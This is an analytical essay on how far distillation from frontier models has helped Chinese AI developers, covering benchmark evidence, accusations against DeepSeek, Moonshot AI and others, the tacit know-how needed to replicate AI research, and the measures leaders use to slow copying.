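*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), the first careful study of imitation, found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers learned its style much better than its facts. Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Paid raters judged the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but automatic tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the training data hardly covered. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base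 models than from imitation.

By January 2025 open base models were much better, and DeepSeek could train them on R1's step-by-step reasoning. It fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, most of which contained this reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that the examples total around 4 billion tokens, about 27 times as many as Gudibande and colleagues used.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
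|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept about nine-tenths of R1's score on the AIME, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept just over a third. Even the smallest scored more than twice the 12% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4o. How much a student loses depends heavily on the subject. The smallest solved 84% of the problems in MATH, which are competition problems easier than the AIME's. It scored only 34% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, where guessing would score 25%. A small model can apparently learn from a few billion tokens how to work through a math problem,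 but it has little room for the knowledge that a chemistry question requires. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match the teacher's broad range of abilities.

Epoch AI describes these students as having matched R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper reports plain fine-tuning on written examples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Text alone was therefore enough to train them, though it included R1's full reasoning, which most closed models hide.

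DeepSeek also ran large-scale reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, without any of R1's examples, and the model reached 47% on the AIME. A model of the same size trained on R1's answers scored 72.6%. This is probably the best public evidence that a developer can gain more from training on a stronger model's outputs than from doing its own reinforcement learning. But these models were fairly small, and R1-Zero, built on a much larger base model, had reached 77.9% without examples.

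The compute saved by using a teacher is harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that on GPQA, R1's students performed like ordinary models with several times as much pretraining, and on MATH, like models with a hundred or more times as much. The gap between these figures makes both doubtful guides to general ability. Olmo 3 offers a broader comparison, since it beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Epoch AI treats a factor of six as the upper limit on distillation's contribution.

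Even a clear improvement after distillation may not come from the teacher's knowledge. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained more than 4,000 small networks on images, sounds and text. Some of the students had a real teacher, and others had a dummy that gave every possible answer the same probability and so contained no information about the task. The dummy often produced the largest gains in accuracy. Some of the benefit of distillation may therefore come from reducing a student's overconfidence about its training examples. When a student became significantly more like its teacher, it tended to copy the teacher's mistakes more than its correct answers.

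These results may not carry over well to frontier models. In the main experiments, the teacher and student had the same design and training data, so the teacher had little extra to pass on. Claude and GPT, however, were trained with data and extensive reinforcement learning that a follower does not have.

The strongest model is often not the best teacher, either. Lambert reports that the teams behind Olmo 3 and OpenThoughts, another open project, have struggled to improve their fine-tuning data by switching to stronger teachers. The best open data set of this kind still uses answers from QwQ-32B, an old Qwen reasoning model. One possible reason, which Lambert and Brand discuss in a July 2026 Interconnects podcast, is that earlier training may have suited the student to one teacher's way of reasoning. Lambert says he does not know whether fine-tuning on Claude's hidden reasoning would make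 an Olmo model smarter. If stronger models are generally not better teachers, access to the newest model helps a follower less than one would expect, and losing that access would do less harm.

### Why imitation weakens on long tasks

The AIME and GPQA ask questions that a model answers in one go. Much of the commercial value of recent models comes from longer work, such as repairing a large program, in which each step depends on the ones before it. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, explains why imitation should do worse there. If a student has a small chance *ε* of departing from what its teacher would do at each step, and the chances are independent, then over *n* steps

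chance of no departure = (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A small difference in reliability between a student model and its teacher could produce a short lag on brief questions and a much longer one on long tasks. If the student is 99% reliable at each step and the teacher 99.5%, they would complete a five-step task without error 95% and 98% of the time, a difference that would barely show on a benchmark. Over 100 steps, those rates fall to 37% and 61%. AISI found roughly this pattern when it tested GLM-5.2's hacking skills.

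A model can still succeed after a mistake if it can recover. But when a student model learns only from its teacher's successful work, its training data includes few of the situations that its own mistakes create, so it gets little practice at recovering from them. Reinforcement learning provides that practice, because the model makes its own mistakes in training and earns a reward only if it recovers. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, uses this argument to question whether querying a frontier model is enough to copy it.

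The formula exaggerates the problem in some ways. Departing from the teacher's path is often harmless, since a program can be written in many ways. Reasoning models also notice and correct errors in their written reasoning, and a student trained on this reasoning learns something about how to recover from mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses the problem more directly, because the teacher scores the student's own attempts. Followers also rarely rely on imitation alone. The argument applies to a model that has only been fine-tuned on another model's answers, and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were also trained in other ways.

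### How much text the followers took

OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation early in 2026 (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Anthropic gave the most detailed figures. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in February and added Alibaba in June. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, collected the figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. An exchange is one request to Claude and its reply, and the last column assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange.

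| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main targets | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million | software engineering, reasoning with tools, long tasks | 288 billion |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | programming, use of tools | 130 billion |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million | programming, data analysis, computer use, vision | 34 billion |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions | 1.5 billion |

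Nobody outside Anthropic has checked these counts. Anthropic says the companies broke its terms of service and its ban on use from China. It says Alibaba's exchanges took place between 22 April and 5 June 2026, which works out at about 640,000 a day.

Epoch AI rounds MiniMax's total to 10 million exchanges and estimates that they contain about 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek needed to distil R1 into its students. Lambert estimated in Interconnects that MiniMax and Moonshot AI together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set was about 20 billion tokens. Lambert thinks the amount of data the two companies collected could meaningfully improve a model if the company training it works out how to use it. Successive exchanges in long programming sessions may repeat much of the same text, so the amount of distinct training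 material could be much smaller.

DeepSeek, the best-known company on the list, had by far the fewest exchanges. Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and guessed that a small team had been experimenting. However, the figures cover only Claude, and only the activity that Anthropic noticed and attributed.

Other evidence comes from the models' own writing. Epoch AI describes an analysis that arranges models in a kind of family tree, based on words and phrases that some of them use unusually often. The results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give these results, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models may have trained on text from DeepSeek's.

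The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI in September went further than Anthropic and listed the models that each company had used. The list for DeepSeek has problems beyond the two late entries already mentioned, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. At least eight of its twelve models, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, came out after R1's release in January 2025. Three came out after mid-2025, when the advisory says this phase of distillation ended. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek kept updating through 2025. Even so, the list cannot show that distillation produced the R1 released in January, and only the GPT-4 family on it was available in time to have been used for that model.

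China's Ministry of Commerce responded for the whole industry in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said that the American accusations lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. DeepSeek had earlier issued a limited denial about R1, and Moonshot AI's answers concerned Kimi K3.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

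Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, five weeks after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Within a week of K3's launch, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of taking Fable's outputs to build K3, Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. The September advisory repeated the charge, saying Moonshot AI had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. Researchers quickly objected that officials had shown no evidence, Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

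Moonshot AI's denials do not rule out some distillation from Claude. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Huang Zhenxin, who runs the company's business with corporate customers. He denied that K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model and credited its performance to original changes in its design, including a training method that he said gets as much out of 20 trillion tokens of data as would normally take 40 trillion. A model could have all those improvements and still have learned from some of Claude's answers. Taboga writes that the company has neither confirmed nor denied using such data.

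In 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a Chinese financial news item, Moonshot AI employee Randy Xia jokes that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so his company must hold a Guinness record for training a frontier model in 15 days. Anthropic first released Fable on 9 June, and Xia was apparently counting from the end of a restriction on access to it.

Even five weeks is too short to build K3 from Fable. A full training run may take three months, and thezvi gives early 2026 as the reported cutoff for K3's training data, before Fable was on sale. Moonshot AI must have settled K3's design and size, and done most of its pretraining, without Fable. But fine-tuning a finished base model is much quicker, so a few billion tokens of Fable's answers could have gone into the last weeks of work. Xia's joke therefore rebuts only the stronger accusation, that K3 was built from Fable.

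Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3, given the timing, though it could help Moonshot AI's later models. Thezvi thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3, probably with Fable as the main source, but was "clearly nothing close to the whole story". He notes that K3 fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So there was no sudden jump for Fable to explain, although earlier distillation may have helped create the trend.

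One theory is that K3 is oddly weak at hacking because it was trained on Fable's answers. Fable refuses many requests about cyberattacks, so a student model would see few examples of that work and might end up better at ordinary programming than at breaking into systems. Security testers found this pattern in K3. But one commenter in an online discussion that thezvi quotes had seen the same weakness in every open-weight model and thought poor reasoning was a more likely cause.

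Older Claude models are more plausible teachers for K3 than Fable. By February, five months before K3's launch, Anthropic had attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot AI. Taboga observes that those exchanges concentrated on programming, tool use and multi-step reasoning, the same areas as K3's best reported results. But every developer was working on those areas in 2026, so the match is not strong evidence. Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who publicly attacked the release because he thinks open models make frontier research less profitable, accepted that distillation could not account for K3's performance.

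### Whether distillation is the core or a head start

The American agencies call distillation the core of Chinese companies' work. Lambert and Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, think it mainly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, where most of the improvement now happens.

Millidge points out that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. Another model's attempts are a poor substitute because they don't show what this model would do. Examples from a teacher model give it a "cold start", enough skill to solve some problems and begin earning rewards. Millidge thinks developers seldom get stuck at this point. The difficult problems come later, and a follower has to solve them for itself: building varied practice tasks that the model can't cheat on, writing reliable checkers and keeping thousands of chips busy.

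A cold start can still save a lot of computing. With DeepSeek's method, for example, a model learns nothing from a question if all 16 of its attempts are wrong. If it solves a certain kind of problem 1% of the time, only about 15% of its groups of 16 attempts will contain a right answer. If a teacher's examples raise its success rate to 20%, about 97% will, so the same number of attempts yields more than six times as many useful questions. The examples add almost nothing on problems the model already solves fairly often.

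This fits Lambert's view that distillation helps most when a company enters an unfamiliar field. His example is CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics on which American models were far ahead. A follower could collect some of their solutions, fine-tune its own model on them, and then start reinforcement learning from the resulting model. He thinks this might gain it a few months in that field. In mathematics and programming, where Chinese models are already strong, he expects distillation to help much less.

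Millidge says a company that lost access to American models could have its own model make many attempts and train on the successful ones. This works but wastes computing power. The company could also pay experts to write out solutions, as American companies do, which he describes as distilling from humans. China has plenty of such experts, and he thinks its companies use Claude because it is cheaper and less trouble.

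Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, argues that distillation is becoming more important as reinforcement learning grows, because a lab that is behind can use the best closed models to grade its own model's attempts. Lambert replied that a large training run involves tens of millions of attempts, so grading them with a model like Fable would be prohibitively expensive and slow. At Fable's listed price of $10 per million tokens read, grading 30 million attempts would cost $3 million if each were 10,000 tokens long and $30 million if each were 100,000, not counting the cost of the written grades. Alibaba could afford either amount, so speed may be the bigger obstacle. Lambert also doubts that Fable would grade better than a small model built for the purpose. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader, but 150,000 exchanges would cover only half a percent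 of 30 million attempts.

The open-weight models provide a rough test of how far distillation can take a developer. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, read its full reasoning and train on as much of it as they like. Lambert and Brand point out that if distillation were enough to catch up, other developers would easily have matched these models. They haven't, and the best American open models remain well behind Moonshot AI's. So access to a strong teacher model isn't enough to catch up, though the comparison can't show whether Moonshot AI would have done as well without one.

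Some models have beaten their supposed teachers. The White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only look comparable on selected benchmarks. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) tested this with ten break-in exercises based on security flaws his group had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. The flaws were not public, so no developer could have trained on them. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, from which it had allegedly been distilled. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which faced the same allegation, regularly beat Opus 4.6. A small Qwen model that can run on a laptop also won some of the exercises.

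Ten exercises in one field are a small sample, and Lebovic found that the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were still ahead of GLM-5.1. But pure imitation would rarely produce a student better than its teacher. If Zhipu AI did distil Opus 4.6, it must have added something else, most likely reinforcement learning. If it did not, the result is evidence of the company's own skill and is unrelated to distillation.

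On present evidence, "core" is too strong a word for distillation's contribution to the best Chinese models. Lambert's claim that the February campaigns were not a "crucial" factor is easier to defend, though he and Millidge build models from synthetic data themselves and oppose restrictions or doubt their value. DeepSeek's comparison at 32 billion parameters shows that distillation can give a small model a very large head start. Nobody has publicly measured whether much of that head start survives the long reinforcement learning used to train a frontier model.

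Florian Brand describes most of an experiment that would measure how much capability passes through a model's outputs. A developer would fine-tune several copies of one base model on the same questions and the same number of tokens. One copy would learn from the newest Claude model, another from an open model two generations older, and a third could learn from the base model's own successful attempts. Each copy would then go through identical reinforcement learning and be tested on private tasks, including some that take hours. The most useful result would be how much extra reinforcement learning the other copies needed to match the one that learned from Claude. Distillation would be a convenience if they caught up quickly, but the agencies would have a much better case if they needed several times as much computing or never caught up.

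Brand does not expect a Chinese company to publish such a study, because the company would have to reveal how it got Claude's reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI don't have this problem, because they own the teacher models and can read their hidden reasoning. They also have enough chips to run the comparison on a large open-weight base model.

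## How much AI research still depends on unwritten know-how

Strong AI teams have several times rebuilt a rival's result from publications within months, which none of the laser builders Collins interviewed had managed. But the AI teams usually had to work out something the publications left out, which took compute and experience. AI models can now do some of this work.

### Rebuilding from papers

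In May 2020 OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, but did not release the weights or the training software. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of 2022 case studies by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities, traced the models that followed. DeepMind trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months. A team at Meta was the first to explicitly attempt a copy and succeed, releasing OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3.

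Meta spent little of that time on its copy of GPT-3. Cottier estimates that 11 people built it in 78 days, including 33 days of training. They published about four months after training ended, so they must have started roughly 16 months after GPT-3 appeared. OpenAI's project had taken 25 people 92 days. Meta's final training run cost about $1.7 million, a seventh of what OpenAI had paid, mostly because chips had improved.

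A model as large as GPT-3 has to run on many chips at once, and OpenAI had not explained or released the software it used to divide up the work. Researchers at Nvidia released a free tool for this, Megatron-LM. According to *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022), Meta and three other developers of GPT-3-like models built on it. A graduate student who had copied the smaller GPT-2 said that with this code and enough money, a high-school student could do the same.

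EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also set out to copy GPT-3 but produced only a 20-billion-parameter model, using about 30% of GPT-3's compute. The cloud company CoreWeave provided the chips for free, and two people did most of the work. Cottier ranks compute as the biggest obstacle for groups trying to match GPT-3, and experience in training large models as the second.

The academics who rebuilt AlphaFold 2 had much less published detail to work from. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) presented their system, RoseTTAFold, on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published its full paper. Until then, according to Epoch AI, they knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention and went straight from the aligned sequences of related proteins to a structure, but they did not know its exact architecture,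 which errors the training penalised, or DeepMind's other training methods. They trained for four weeks on 64 chips, which Epoch AI estimates was about half of AlphaFold 2's compute, and came within ten points of its accuracy. But they already had experience with the problem. *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction* describes RoseTTAFold as an extension of Rosetta, an older family of tools, so the case also shows how much prior skill can shorten a delay.

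A later project, OpenFold, had DeepMind's paper and trained model. It lacked the training code and data, which DeepMind did not release, as *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* notes. The OpenFold team wrote its own code and used a rebuilt data set whose sequence alignments take millions of processor-hours to compute. *OpenProteinSet* reports that the resulting model scored 73.8 on 90 test structures, compared with 74.6 for AlphaFold 2. One stage of training required predictions for 270,000 proteins from an earlier version of the model. The team could not afford to train that version, so it used DeepMind's weights to make the predictions.

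Reasoning models provide more recent and stronger evidence that a published algorithm may not be enough to reproduce a result. In *DAPO* (2025), a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong tried to repeat DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. DeepSeek had published the algorithm and reported a score of 47% on the AIME, but the team's first attempt scored 30%.

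The team then diagnosed the problems one at a time. One was that the standard settings let a single update raise a token's probability by at most a fifth. A token with a 1% chance could rise only to 1.2%, while one with a 90% chance effectively had no limit, so the model soon stopped trying anything unusual. The team raised the limit, and also stopped penalising sound reasoning just because the answer was cut off for length. The last and largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from replacing questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. On 17 March 2025, about two months after R1 came out, the final model beat DeepSeek's score with half as many training steps.

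All these corrections fit in a few lines of text or code, and the DAPO team published them about eight weeks after the R1 paper appeared. In Collins's terms they were relational tacit knowledge, which DeepSeek could have written down. The DAPO team suspects that the R1 paper omitted critical details, though DeepSeek may not have realised that others would need them.

| Follower | What it copied | Delay | Resources | Missing from the publications | Result |
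|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (Meta) | GPT-3 | 23 months | 11 people, $1.7 million final run | software for training on many chips | roughly equal |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | GPT-3 | 21 months | mostly two people, donated chips | the same software | weaker |
| RoseTTAFold (University of Washington and others) | AlphaFold 2 | 7 months | 64 chips for four weeks | exact design and training method | 80 against 90 |
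| DAPO (ByteDance and others) | DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter experiment | 2 months | half of DeepSeek's training steps | corrections to the algorithm | 50% against 47% |

A May 2025 survey of R1 copies, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), found that several had reached comparable performance even though DeepSeek had not released every detail. Some had more than the paper to work from. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) reports that Hugging Face's Open-R1 project planned to begin by training on R1's own reasoning. DAPO used only reinforcement learning, with no training on R1's reasoning, so it is better evidence of what others can learn from a paper.

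Teams that fail to replicate a result seldom publish, so famous replications make copying look easier than it is. A 2019 study by Edward Raff, cited in *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), gives a fairer figure. Of 255 attempts to reproduce machine-learning papers without the authors' code, 162, or 64%, succeeded. That is far higher than the rate Collins found for the laser, but more than a third of the attempts still failed, and few of those papers can have needed anything like a frontier training run. Papers also still leave out basic facts. Salunkhe and colleagues could take the amount of compute an experiment required directly from only 20 of 100 recent papers.

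### What researchers take with them

A follower can learn that something works without learning how to do it. Google had the chips and researchers to build a model like GPT-3 in 2020, but Cottier estimates that the company took 18 months to surpass it, mainly because it had not been paying much attention to larger language models. GPT-3 gave Google a reason to try, and Cottier's best guess is that knowing about it sped up both Google and DeepMind by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. He could not tell how much of this speedup came from the paper, from inside information, or from the excitement when people began posting what the model could do.

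None of that requires researchers to change jobs, and it is harder to test how much know-how spreads when they do. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and became the last author listed on the Gopher paper. He told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 later added "an organizational push". His experience presumably helped, but DeepMind also had plenty of chips and other researchers. Anthropic would be a better test, because its founders included several of the people who made GPT-3. One outside guess is that it matched GPT-3 internally within about six months of starting, but it published nothing at the time to confirm this.

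In *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025) identified about 2,000 leading AI scientists, traced some 22,000 of their students and postdoctoral researchers in the United States, and looked at the companies that hired them. Those companies became 8–13% more productive, and the effect grew over time. Baviskar and colleagues describe frontier AI knowledge as "highly tacit", which would explain why companies need to hire the people who have it, but they assume that it is tacit and do not measure it. The companies may also have improved for other reasons. The study covers listed companies in many industries, so it can't show what a researcher who leaves OpenAI brings to a rival.

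The progress of Chinese companies suggests that know-how does not travel mainly with people. Epoch AI notes that the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and that the companies clustered around San Francisco probably gain most from knowledge that spreads locally. If followers depended on hiring experienced people from the leaders, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI should be years behind. They have evidently built up most of the necessary experience themselves, or got it from published work and models.

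The law protects explicit knowledge better than tacit knowledge. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, and later OpenAI, alleging that people leaving for OpenAI had taken confidential material. A court can order someone to return files but can't make a researcher forget which experiments failed, and California generally doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. No published study has followed researchers who move between the leading developers to check whether the new employer then catches up faster in their specialty.

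### How AI differs from a laser

Much of what made the older technologies hard to copy does not apply to software. Megatron-LM reached Meta exactly as Nvidia had written it, and no step in training a model depends on grease from someone's skin. Feedback is also more informative, because a laser either worked or did not, whereas the DAPO team could make one change and see the score rise from 36% to 38% before making the next.

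The same code does not always give the same result. Salunkhe and colleagues found that their computers seldom matched the hardware and software used for a paper, so repeating the paper's set-up was often not enough. Small random differences between training runs also change the scores, and an inexperienced researcher can mistake luck for progress.

Researchers get quick feedback only from small experiments. The Glasgow physicists could hang a crystal in twenty different ways, but no developer can repeat a three-month training run twenty times. Researchers have to judge from small trials which data to include, which improvements will still work at full scale, and what to do when a run goes wrong. Cottier found in *Publication decisions for large language models* (2022) that researchers at leading companies still had strong incentives to publish details of their training. Commercial developers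 now publish much less, so most of the remaining unwritten knowledge is probably about how to make these judgments.

Part of the skill in large-scale training is wasting less compute. Cottier knew of only one team, at Google, that had got about half of its chips' theoretical speed in a large training run. EleutherAI's volunteers got 38%, about a quarter less than the best team could have got from the same chips. That is a real handicap, but a much smaller one than a tenfold shortage of chips. Choosing the wrong experiments could waste far more compute.

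### What experiment spending reveals

The amount of compute a team spends on finding out what to do is a rough measure of what it does not yet know. Cottier's cost estimates use a ratio that expresses this:

*K* = compute for the whole project / compute for the final training run

The share of compute spent on everything besides the final run is 1 − 1/*K*, so a team that knew exactly what to do would have a *K* close to 1. A researcher at an AI company told Cottier that he would expect at least an even split between the final run and everything else, or a *K* of 2. A team learning from scratch might spend ten times as much compute on experiments as on the final run, for a *K* of 11 and a share of 91%. EleutherAI spent only a third of its compute on preliminary work, for a *K* of 1.5. One of its leading contributors credited practice on similar, smaller models and probably some luck.

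Epoch AI's data imply that *K* is well above 2 for MiniMax and Zhipu AI. But the leaders' *K* is high too, so the followers' *K* partly reflects what nobody knows yet. Some of the followers' experiments must also be for their own inventions. Isolating the missing know-how would require comparing what a leader and a follower each spent to reach the same capability. The nearest public figure, DeepSeek's cost for R1, excludes earlier trials.

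### Whether models can supply the know-how

Until recently a company that lacked experienced researchers had to hire or train them. It can now also ask an AI model to reproduce a paper or choose the next experiment.

Salunkhe and colleagues tested the first of these. They asked four AI agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and gave them whatever the authors had released. When this included code, data and weights, the best agent reproduced 41% of the results. The best rate was 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% when it had to write the code.

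Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their compute allowance, so lack of compute was not the problem. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any of it against the paper's numbers. The agents failed most of the time even when they had everything they needed, so many of the failures reflect their own weaknesses rather than gaps in the papers. Three of the agents ran on open-weight models and the fourth on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. The strongest closed models would probably do better.

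Choosing experiments is closer to what people usually mean by research skill. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured it on eight unpublished AI research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate coding agent, the same for everyone, carried them out on a single chip, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two tackled each problem with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt on each problem became the standard. A model's score, roughly, is

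compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed / chip time the model needed to reach the same result

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a result and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% range | Quality of final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
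| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Best human attempt on each problem | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| GLM 5.3 (Zhipu AI) | 0.59 | 0.33–1.49 | 0.89 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 0.45 | 0.31–0.71 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, at an average cost of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The best models' efficiency relative to those attempts has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. That December, *TastyBench*, an earlier test, was still "quite confident" that no model had superhuman research taste, but it had asked models to judge papers, not run experiments.

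The quality of the final results has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. The Chinese models look much closer to the leaders on this measure. Given the full 40 hours, they get most of the way to the experts' result but waste more compute.

TasteVal's problems are much tidier than frontier research. Each has a clear score that takes minutes to compute, and someone else has already decided it is worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be chance, but it is what one would expect if knowing what to measure is part of the skill.

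The best human experts also began by measuring how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. The models lacked this habit, and Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The Glasgow physicists had to learn similar patience from a colleague, but this habit would be easy to write down as an instruction.

None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an invented idea, meaning a component not already in published research, and neither did any of the humans' official submissions. Most of the stronger work, by both people and models, combined known methods. This lack of invention matters less to a follower than to a leader, because a follower needs to reproduce a known kind of result.

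Models are weaker at judging which research is worth doing. Anthropic asked experienced safety researchers to compare proposed experiments and kept 92 pairs on which it had reliable preferences. It estimates that another researcher would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Its best model agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers agreed with one another little better than chance before Anthropic had them discuss their scores and dropped the unsure ones. Judgement about what to study may therefore be partly personal preference, which no company could copy from another.

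### Who gains from rented research skill

If models supply research skill, companies with little of their own gain most. Suppose a newcomer's staff use experimental compute only a quarter as efficiently as the best experts, while a leader's staff are already at the expert level. Renting a model with a multiplier of 2.3 would bring both companies to 2.3 times the expert level, which is about a ninefold improvement for the newcomer but only a 2.3-fold improvement for the leader. The one-quarter figure is invented, but any company with weak researchers and good access to the best model would gain more than the leader. Unwritten know-how would become much less of a barrier for such a company, and most of the remaining barrier would be access to chips.

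DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, however, already have skilled researchers. They would gain about as much as a leader from renting the same model, and less if they had to use their own. Opus 5.5's multiplier is 3.9 times GLM 5.3's. If a follower had a tenth of the leader's chips and relied on GLM 5.3 while the leader used Opus 5.5, its effective compute for experiments would be 1/39 of the leader's. Renting Opus 5.5 would reduce the gap to a factor of ten. At the recent rate of improvement, a factor of 3.9 equals about six months of progress. These figures are rough, since the ranges are wide and TasteVal runs one experiment at a time, whereas frontier developers run many at once.

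The leaders also have advantages over anyone who rents their models. They can use a new model before they sell it, and Anthropic does not allow Chinese companies to use Claude at all. Customers also face refusals. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each refused one of TasteVal's eight problems, and Jaffe and Sherburn dropped the original Fable 5 because it refused so much of the work. More compute may also improve a model's judgement. Making Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments appeared to make it about 1.4 times as efficient, for 53% more money, though the margin of error includes no gain. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought that the leaders' gains from using their own models for research were perhaps noticeable but not yet large, and expected them to grow. If they do, the leaders could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

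So renting skill from AI models probably helps newcomers join the followers, while early access to better models helps the leaders widen their lead over the strongest followers. The size of both effects depends on whether skill shown on a single chip carries over to large training runs.

A leading developer could measure how much AI research still depends on unwritten know-how by giving several outside teams the same base model, the same chips and a written description of one of its unpublished methods. Some teams would have experienced researchers and others would not. Within each group, some teams would work from the description alone, some could also question the method's inventors, and some could use the developer's newest model. The developer would record how much compute each team used, including on failed attempts, to match the original result, and repeat the test at a larger scale.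 If inexperienced teams with the newest model did as well as experienced teams that could question the inventors, a lack of know-how would no longer hold back anyone with chips and access to the model. If they did well in the small test but fell behind in the large one, the know-how that is still hard to copy would be about training at scale.

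## Whether leaders can slow the copying

A company that sells access to a model can make it slower and more expensive for customers to learn from the model's answers, but can't prevent it. American developers have hidden their models' reasoning, limited who can use the strongest models and closed accounts that seemed to be collecting answers in bulk. Anthropic says its defences have greatly reduced the amount of text that followers collect from Claude, but nobody has yet shown that these defences have lengthened its lead.

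### Hiding a model's reasoning

The reasoning a model writes before its answer is especially useful to a follower because it shows how to solve the problem. OpenAI has hidden this reasoning since o1, and Anthropic also gives customers only a summary. Followers can still train on the summaries and answers, so hiding the reasoning makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it.

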